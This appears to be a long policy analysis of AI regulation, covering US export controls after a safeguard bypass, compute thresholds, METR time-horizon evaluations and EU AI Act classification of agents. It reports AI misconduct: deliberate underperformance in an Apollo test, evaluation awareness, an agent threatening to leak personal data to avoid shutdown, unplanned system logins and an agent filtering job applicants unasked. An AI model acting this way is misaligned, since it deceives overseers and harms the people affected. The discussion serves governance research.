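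The concern about the bypass was about capability, and it shows how capability in software differs from capability in a machine such as a freeze-dryer. Between Tuesday and Friday, officials learned of a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards and raised their estimate of what the public could do with the model, although Anthropic hadn't retrained it. A regulator with a capability trigger for AI would have to decide whether to judge a model with its safeguards working, with them removed, or somewhere in between, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same product if judged without safeguards.

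Lutnick then restricted access by nationality, which is a poor proxy for purpose or capability. This allows access for an American criminal but not for a security researcher at a German hospital. Nationality is also hard to check at this scale. Under the November chip rule, a seller has to find out who owns the companies that use a data centre, but Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of what it called "hundreds of millions of people".

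Greenberg Traurig warns that AI agents make it even harder to sort users by nationality. A company may have built a model into an internal tool or an autonomous agent, and a foreign employee may use the model that way without knowing it. If the hypothetical software-repair agent had run on Mythos 5, the hospital and the extortionist would both have lost access on June 12. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American extortionist could have kept using the agent, while a hospital with one Canadian engineer would have had to keep her away from it or wait for a licence. The order would not have addressed the agent's unplanned login to the manufacturer's systems, because it restricted only who could use the model.

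The controls ended for reasons that had little to do with nationality. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials had approved a list of users. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A better classifier limits what a customer working for foreign military intelligence can get from the model, but it doesn't make a customer less likely to work for foreign military intelligence.

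The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why a gap in the old ones justified a worldwide ban. Lutnick may have acted on the first report, and the tests may later have shown that the danger was smaller than he had feared.

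Besides the one safeguard, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, share serious bypasses quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that had begun before the letter. The June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary process for such cooperation, but Anthropic made these promises after a dispute in which Commerce could keep its models off the market.

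Two proposals would make similar decisions more predictable. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has started drafting a scale for how severe a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control based on them, using a holding category already in the regulations. All developers would then know the threshold, though it would need continual updating as models improved.

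### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that giving access to a model is not a release of technology. It also argued that Claude's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

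A week later Commerce withdrew the controls. The government could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide, and Legion could reply that Commerce might impose such controls again. Lutnick had supported that reply in his letter of June 26 by reserving the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. By early December, no ruling or dismissal had been publicly reported.

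By then, European officials had complained about depending on decisions made in Washington, and Lawfare argues that the lost trust will be hard to rebuild. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. Advertisements from rivals don't show that many customers left. But if some did move to open-weight models, neither a later letter to an American provider nor a new classifier would affect their access.

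## Compute and capability thresholds for AI models

Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted two products by name, and no developer could have known in advance that its model would be next. A published threshold avoids that problem. For AI models, lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold, a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They use compute as a proxy for capability because bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

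### Counting the operations

A dense language model is one that uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on every piece of text. For such models engineers use a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his then colleagues at OpenAI popularised this estimate of six operations per parameter per token in 2020.

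Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, and California sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Meta used almost four times the European threshold to train Llama, but would have needed more than two and a half times as much computation as it used to reach California's.

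Many newer models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and the estimate should count only that fraction. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token needs about a tenth of the computation. The formula also leaves out most of the computation used in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good attempts. A developer can calculate the total from its own records, but outsiders usually have to guess because laboratories keep these numbers from their competitors.

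### Where lawmakers drew the lines

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider has extra duties. A provider can argue that a model above this threshold is less capable than presumed, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as subject to the same duties.

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of models above 10²⁶. It exempted published weights, as well as unpublished models no more powerful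 than the best published ones, because a foreign buyer could download an equivalent. BIS rescinded the rule before enforcing it, so the threshold was never tested on exports.

California adopted the same number in September 2025. Under SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier model is a foundation model (one that can serve many purposes) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, among other duties. According to the California Assembly's analysis, several changes, including a higher revenue threshold, narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents.

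New York's RAISE Act now has the same two tests: more than 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

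A company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Legislators use revenue thresholds to spare start-ups and universities the paperwork, on the theory that a rich company can afford a compliance department. As a result, a small company with a very large model has only the lighter duties, and a rich company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has none. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the state's main design decisions.

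Both laws also apply only to the developer, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes in its comparison of frontier rules. Whether they covered the hypothetical software-repair agent would depend on how much computation went into its underlying model, regardless of what the hospital connected the agent to. The extortionist would have no duties under either law, but would still be subject to criminal law.

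### Frontier models below the line

The best recent evidence about compute as a proxy for capability comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports that the company said many had used "considerably less" and that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

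The word "most" allows for exceptions, and one person replying to that post guessed that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, were over the threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one such model is enough. But the duties that apply to individual frontier models would not cover the smaller Claude models, even those that outperformed every other model on the market at release.

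Anthropic is the only source for the figures. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that publishing them hurt the company competitively, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also thought that Anthropic trained more efficiently than its rivals, a view that favours the newly listed company. But Anthropic seems to have little reason to invent the figures, since they support a rule that would bring more of its own models under regulation. McCandlish said the company had backed the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold in SB 53 as a starting point, and since June had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

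*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, 10²⁵ after about 15 months and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. About 15 months also separate California's adoption of the 10²⁶ threshold from the start of New York's law in January 2027. By then, a developer might use a tenth of the computation to match a model that was just over the threshold when California adopted it, so Anthropic's proposed cut would do little more than restore the threshold to its original strength.

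That calculation assumes a steady average rate, but progress is uneven, and some improvements may help only in large training runs. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, though, in about two years developers could match the capability of a model at today's threshold with a tenth of the compute.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicted two kinds of drift: cheaper computation, which is a reason to raise a threshold, and better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that better algorithms have already brought capable models below the threshold. The revenue test makes lowering the threshold less burdensome, because a university that crosses 10²⁵ would still avoid the heavier duties.

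McCandlish also said that relying on the compute line alone had left the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) likewise reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Compute may not be the only reason, since the law also limits which kinds of incident developers must report.

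Kaplan mainly discussed a different proxy, pretraining loss. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so a developer couldn't avoid a limit just by training more efficiently.

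For agents, however, loss leaves out an important stage of training. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two agents built from the same pretrained model would have the same loss even if one had then been trained for months to break into computer systems.

### Testing for the capability itself

A regulator could instead assess directly whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Several developers say they already do this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

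To test for it, an evaluator can give novices a harmless simulation of some of the steps and compare the success rates of those with and without access to the model. This measures what lawmakers care about much more closely than a count of operations does, but it is slow and expensive. If 20% of novices succeed alone and 30% succeed with the model, the developer still has to decide whether that difference is too large.

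Biologists have more experience than most people specifying dangerous capabilities in advance. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues drew on earlier work on dual-use research to propose a list of capabilities of concern for AI models trained on biological data. They prioritised capabilities that could contribute to a large outbreak. Such a list can cover specialised models trained with far less compute than SB 53's threshold. Like the pathogen lists, it misses dangers that nobody included, but it doesn't need an entry for every organism because it is based on outcomes.

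The federal government has also begun to use direct measurement. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government, provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a category of "covered frontier models". Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training models on its questions and attackers from using it to learn what to study. But it also prevents developers from scoring their own models and outsiders from checking the results. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic tested other companies' models on the same flaws, which nobody outside the government could do with a classified test.

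A California ballot proposal would combine the two approaches. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the proposal defines frontier AI companies partly by scale, such as their valuation or spending, and partly by whether their systems exceed a capability threshold. A seven-member commission would set that threshold and could change it without a new statute. The commission would need a measure of capability that works on the newest models.

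### METR's time horizon

The best-known general measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times people doing them, or estimates the time where that isn't practical. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

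chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 75% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour ones. The model may take only minutes to do a task that takes a person 12 hours. An employer cannot rely on it to finish such a task, since half of its attempts fail.

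In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Horizons had been about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reached up to 27 hours. If a legislature set a limit at twice the current best horizon, it would expect models to pass it in under four months, quite possibly before the limit became law.

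The models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although METR found that they were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar pattern, with faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer.

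According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people nevertheless often post the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's tasks are too narrow to support that conclusion. They are much better for judging the software-repair agent, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. An agent that negotiates with a hospital's suppliers could be far better or worse than its time horizon suggests.

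Even within software, the measure becomes imprecise at the levels where a regulator would need it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test included few very long tasks, and many of the human times for those tasks were guesses. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, Anthropic could have cited the estimate to argue that the model was exempt, and the regulator could have cited the top of the interval to argue that it was covered. Both readings would have been consistent with the evidence.

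Longer tasks help, and METR has added some, but somebody has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people attempting each, at no less than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily more than a million dollars. This expense arises mainly when evaluators try to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. One successful break-in shows that an agent can break in, but to show that it can't, evaluators need tasks hard enough for it to fail.

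Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got unusual access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A regulator could demand such evidence by law. A company refused a licence on that evidence would know what it was, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's account.

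### From a model's score to an agent's capability

A test measures a model with particular tools and tasks, usually with limits on time and money. The same model may do much more if any of these change. The hospital's agent and the extortionist's run on the same model, so they have the same training compute and time horizon. They differ in their affordances, such as the extortionist's internet connection, which neither number includes.

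An agent's safety also depends on its oversight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attempted a hidden task alongside an ordinary one while another model watched for it. How accurately the monitor detected the hidden task depended on how strong its model was relative to the agent's. An agent that one hospital can safely run with a strong monitor might therefore be unsafe at another hospital with a cheaper, weaker one.

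The number of copies running also makes a large difference. Suppose one copy of the repair agent has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw in a hospital's server. An evaluator who ran it ten times would probably see nothing. If an attacker runs 500 copies and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. In practice the chances aren't fully independent, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. Someone also has to recognise a success among the failures. That is easy for an attack on a server, but finding the best of 500 business plans would mean reading them all. Copies can also divide up a job or share what they learn, which makes testing them one at a time an even poorer guide to what the group can do.

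Some models can tell when somebody is testing them, a difficulty that doesn't arise with freeze-dryers or motorbikes. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, warned that models' ability to distinguish tests from real use had become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

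A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, which makes the test less reliable as evidence of its propensities. Researchers have also seen models underperform on purpose, which could keep them below a capability threshold. In 2024 the safety group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove some of their knowledge. Several models deliberately gave wrong answers. The setting was artificial, and the researchers had practically given the models a motive, but a law that restricts any model scoring above a certain level gives a similar motive to every model that has read the law.

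Evaluators can partly address the risk that a model holds back on capability tests. They can train it further on the tested task, which makes holding back harder, or compare its test score with its performance on work inside the company that developed it. Counting the operations used in training avoids the problem because the total doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### Compute as a first filter

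In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They say it shouldn't by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. Developers can measure compute before there is a model to test, and outsiders can in principle verify it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, similarly prefers compute to other measures of cost but recommends that lawmakers combine it with other evidence.

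On this argument, an overinclusive threshold does little damage, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to run some tests and file a report. Testing a model doesn't imply that it is dangerous, just as screening airport passengers doesn't imply that each one is a suspect.

The underinclusive errors are more serious because a model that the filter misses is never examined more closely. The first check in the 2012 biology policy had the same defect. If most of a leading developer's models fall below 10²⁶, SB 53's filter has started to exclude some of the models it was meant to find. Heim and Koessler's argument supports using a filter in general, but it doesn't justify keeping an outdated threshold.

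California could repair the filter without discarding it. It could lower the threshold, as Anthropic suggests, and keep lowering it. SB 53 already requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. California could also copy the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, which would help if a small model proved unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. Or officials could test a random sample of smaller models, as the 2026 biology policy allows for projects that scientists have declared safe. The sample would give them an estimate of how much the filter misses, which no American regulator now has.

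State officials are considering broader rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put them into effect, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a New York bill that would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

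If California tested every company's models at every stage, it would no longer need a filter to decide which companies to examine. But it would need many examiners, and METR's calculations give some indication of the cost. The state would probably test some models more thoroughly than others, and someone would have to choose which ones before seeing the results.

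## The EU AI Act: classification by intended purpose

The EU AI Act classifies finished AI systems mainly by what their providers intend them to do, and has a separate 10²⁵ presumption for general-purpose models. Most of its duties for finished systems apply only to those that are "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the systems suitably accurate, robust and secure.

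### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the evidence for it is the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not include what the buyer wants to do with the system.

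The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked). The provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse, but the prospect of misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. For example, a spelling checker doesn't become high-risk just because the company selling it can foresee that a few teachers will grade essays with it.

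### Article 6 and Annex III

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Or it may be intended for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses count, though the Commission can add to them. The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

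Human involvement doesn't change the classification. If a program ranks applicants and a manager makes the final choice, the program is still high-risk, because the European Commission treats intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant". But a provider can exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system is intended only to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
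- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a drafted text
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as oddities in a teacher's grading, without replacing the human assessment unless somebody properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their work performance or reliability. The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the written assessment, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

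### The case for classifying by purpose

Two of the Commission's examples show the appeal of classifying by purpose. A program that ranks applicants for an employer is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker is not. Both compare CVs with job descriptions and could run on the same model, so a capability test would give them the same result. The risk differs because the employer has power over the applicants and knows far more about the job than they do, whereas the job-seeker can ignore a bad recommendation.

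The same is true of a camera at an airport gate. The Commission doesn't count the system as remote biometric identification if it only compares a traveller's face with her passport photo to confirm that she is who she claims to be, but does if it also checks her face against a criminal database.

Classifying by purpose also covers harmful systems that are technically modest. A company could train a CV-scoring program with a tiny fraction of the computation in California's threshold, and the program could still reject thousands of qualified women because it learned from past managers who preferred men. A provider that knows its system is for recruitment also knows what to test. It can run the program on real applications and compare the results for men and women, which would be pointless for software that only books meeting rooms.

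Finally, classifying by purpose keeps the duties proportionate to the risk. Employees can use the same general model to plan a canteen menu or to assess an asylum claim, and the Act requires documentation, logs and human oversight only for the second use.

A list of purposes, like a list of pathogens, leaves things out. Annex III has no entry for finding flaws in software. The table of common agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places coding agents under transparency duties and the EU's law on the security of digital products, not in the high-risk tier. The hypothetical software-repair agent would probably be outside that tier too, whether the hospital or the extortionist used it. Any special duties would fall on the developer of the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice for the most capable models requires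 developers to assess four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. So for this agent the Act relies on the model's capability rather than the system's purpose.

### Article 25 and the transfer of duties

Customers don't always use software for the purpose on the box. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

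- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The rule on changed purposes matters most for agents because it expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Once it applies, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified that this help includes technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A provider that refuses can now be fined.

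However, if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to give the new provider any of this help.

### One office agent, three classifications

Suppose a furniture company with 80 employees buys an agent that works in its email, calendar and files. The agent can open attachments and compare CVs from the first day, whatever the provider says it is for.

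In the simplest case, the provider sells the agent only for scheduling, and the furniture company uses it to arrange job interviews. The Commission gives almost the same example, and considers the scheduler exempt as a narrow procedural task because finding a time and sending reminders doesn't affect who gets the job. The provider has to document and register the exemption, and the furniture company has no high-risk duties. If the provider had sold the agent for meetings in general and never mentioned recruitment, Annex III might not apply at all, in which case the provider would have nothing to register.

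The draft guidelines are slightly unclear even on this point. In one passage, the European Commission denies the exemptions to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Later, it denies them to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning purpose. Read literally, the later passage could make a scheduling agent high-risk merely because it is an agent. That passage is probably just a careless summary of the earlier one.

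Suppose the furniture company's personnel manager forwards 200 job applications to the agent and asks for a ranked list. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and because it involves profiling, no exemption applies. The provider's materials mentioned only scheduling, so the company seems to have changed the agent's purpose and become its provider under Article 25. It would have to assess and document software someone else built. The original provider could refuse to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

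A one-line request may not change a system's intended purpose, though, because the provider specifies that purpose and the manager hasn't changed the provider's documents. Her request fits the definition of foreseeable misuse at least as well. A written company policy of ranking every applicant looks more like a new purpose than a single request does, but the Act has no rule for telling them apart. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may provide one.

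The answer also depends on the provider's marketing. If its website had shown the agent picking out the best CVs, the agent would have been high-risk from the start, even though the manager's conduct and the harm to any applicant would have been the same. The provider would have kept its duties, and the furniture company would have had only a deployer's lighter duties.

In the hardest case, the manager asks the agent to arrange ten interviews from an inbox of 60 applications, wrongly thinking that a colleague has already chosen the ten. The agent reads the CVs, invites the ten applicants it rates highest and tells the other 50 that no interview slots are left. This is as bad for those 50 as a deliberate ranking, and probably harder to discover.

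Yet nobody is clearly the provider of a high-risk system. The agent's documented purpose is still scheduling, and the manager hasn't changed it, since she asked only for interviews. Article 25 covers a person or company that modifies the purpose, and doesn't mention a system that takes on a new task by itself. The rule on substantial modification applies only to systems already classed as high-risk. Foreseeable misuse can involve interaction with other systems, but it doesn't affect classification.

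A regulator wanting to act would have two weak arguments. The first relies on a footnote in the draft guidelines, which discusses software for comparing tenders. The European Commission accepts there that such software isn't high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder, provided its use doesn't result in a "de facto selection" of the person instead of the proposal. The regulator could apply the same reasoning to the 50 rejected applicants. But that would make the system's effect decisive, and the Commission insists elsewhere that only intended purpose counts.

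The other argument is that the provider wrongly claimed an exemption, since its agent does more than a narrow procedural task. This is somewhat persuasive if the agent regularly filters applicants. But it applies only to a provider that claimed an exemption, not to one whose materials never mentioned recruitment.

But if the manager finds out and lets the agent carry on choosing, the company has arguably adopted filtering as a purpose and become the provider. This gives the company a reason not to look closely at how the agent picked the ten. American export rules address this by treating wilful avoidance of facts as knowledge, but Article 25 has no equivalent.

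The rejected applicants would still have some protection. European law on discrimination and data protection applies to the employer whether or not the agent is high-risk. But those laws mostly help people after a bad decision, and only if they suspect something went wrong, whereas the high-risk duties are meant to prevent bad decisions.

### Excluding high-risk uses by contract

A provider might try to avoid this by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it was unclear whether such a statement was enough, or whether authorities could look at how customers actually used an agent. They say the draft guidelines provide "much-needed clarity".

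The guidelines make it harder for providers to avoid high-risk classification through disclaimers. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that advertises an agent that "handles all your office work" without excluding high-risk uses such as recruitment has therefore made a high-risk system, even if it never considered those uses. A disclaimer doesn't help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

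But the Commission examines only what the provider communicates. Suppose the office agent's provider excludes recruitment throughout its website, contracts and demonstrations, but half its customers use the agent to rank applicants anyway. Nothing in the draft requires the provider to make the agent refuse such requests, or states that widespread contrary use changes the intended purpose. So the guidelines resolve only part of the uncertainty that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. A provider could forbid every use listed in Annex III, leave the agent's abilities unchanged, and pass the high-risk duties to any customer that ignores the exclusion. The exclusion would also relieve the provider of the duty to help that customer comply.

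That is partly fair. A provider that rules out recruitment use in all its advertising gives up some sales, and a customer who ignores a clear warning is more to blame. But the customer may be a furniture company with no engineers.

American medical-device law allows a broader range of evidence about intended use than the AI Act does. A product's intended use largely determines whether it counts as a medical device and which uses need clearance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Officials can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and salespeople's remarks, as well as from the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

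Acclarent, for example, had clearance to sell a sinus implant for use with saline. Prosecutors argued that its executives intended doctors to fill the implant with a steroid, and their evidence included the implant's design and the company's sales methods. In 2016 a jury convicted two former executives of misdemeanours but acquitted them of fraud. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023.

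Under a rule like this, an office agent with a built-in CV scorer, sold mainly to recruitment agencies, would be a recruitment tool regardless of its terms of service. But since 2021 the FDA's rule has specified that a company doesn't intend an unapproved use of an approved device merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. If a provider knew that customers were ranking applicants with its office agent, but did nothing to encourage them, the agent might therefore avoid being classified as a recruitment tool under the American approach as well. The agent that filtered 50 applicants by itself would avoid that classification under both approaches, since nobody intended it to filter them.

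In its July amendments, the EU went beyond intended purpose in one area. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system has no adequate safeguards to prevent it. The second condition works as a capability trigger, and a provider could not comply with it just by forbidding such use in its terms of service. Deployers, the provider's customers, are still judged by purpose. They break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material.

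A similar test would suit the office agent that filtered applicants. An inspector could give it 60 applications and ten interview slots a hundred times and count how often it chose whom to interview without being asked to. If it often did, the provider would have to fix the agent or accept that it was selling a recruitment tool. The manager, who never intended the agent to choose, would not become a provider. But while lawmakers could specify the forbidden result precisely for sexual images, they would find this much harder for every use in Annex III, and providers would have to test for all of them.

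### How well the duties fit an agent

Even if a regulator classifies an agent as high-risk, the resulting duties may not suit it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. None of these assumptions holds for the office agent. The furniture company decides which inboxes to connect, the agent takes on a task that nobody gave it, and it is unclear whether the customer has become a provider.

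They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in a simulated company and told it to pursue a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. When the agent read emails showing that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment shows that an agent can pursue an innocent purpose by harmful means, although the scenario was artificial and doesn't show how often agents behave this way in real offices.

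Their objection to the accuracy requirement is less specific to agents. They argue that accuracy needs a clear standard of correctness, which many agents' tasks lack. But an ordinary CV-ranking program has the same problem, since nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Recruitment is on the Act's list, so lawmakers were evidently willing to require accuracy even where it is hard to measure.

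Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes in other systems and the people whose rights those actions affect. They therefore advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of what their agent can do and reach. This is sound practical advice. A provider that listed "reads the job-applications inbox" would see the danger that the agent might filter applications without the provider having planned it.

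It is less convincing as an account of how the Act classifies systems. The unplanned filtering involves recruitment, emails to applicants and the applicants' rights, but on the Commission's reading the agent may still not be high-risk, because nobody intended it to select anyone. The provider also cannot complete the inventory alone, because customers keep connecting the agent to new systems after the sale.

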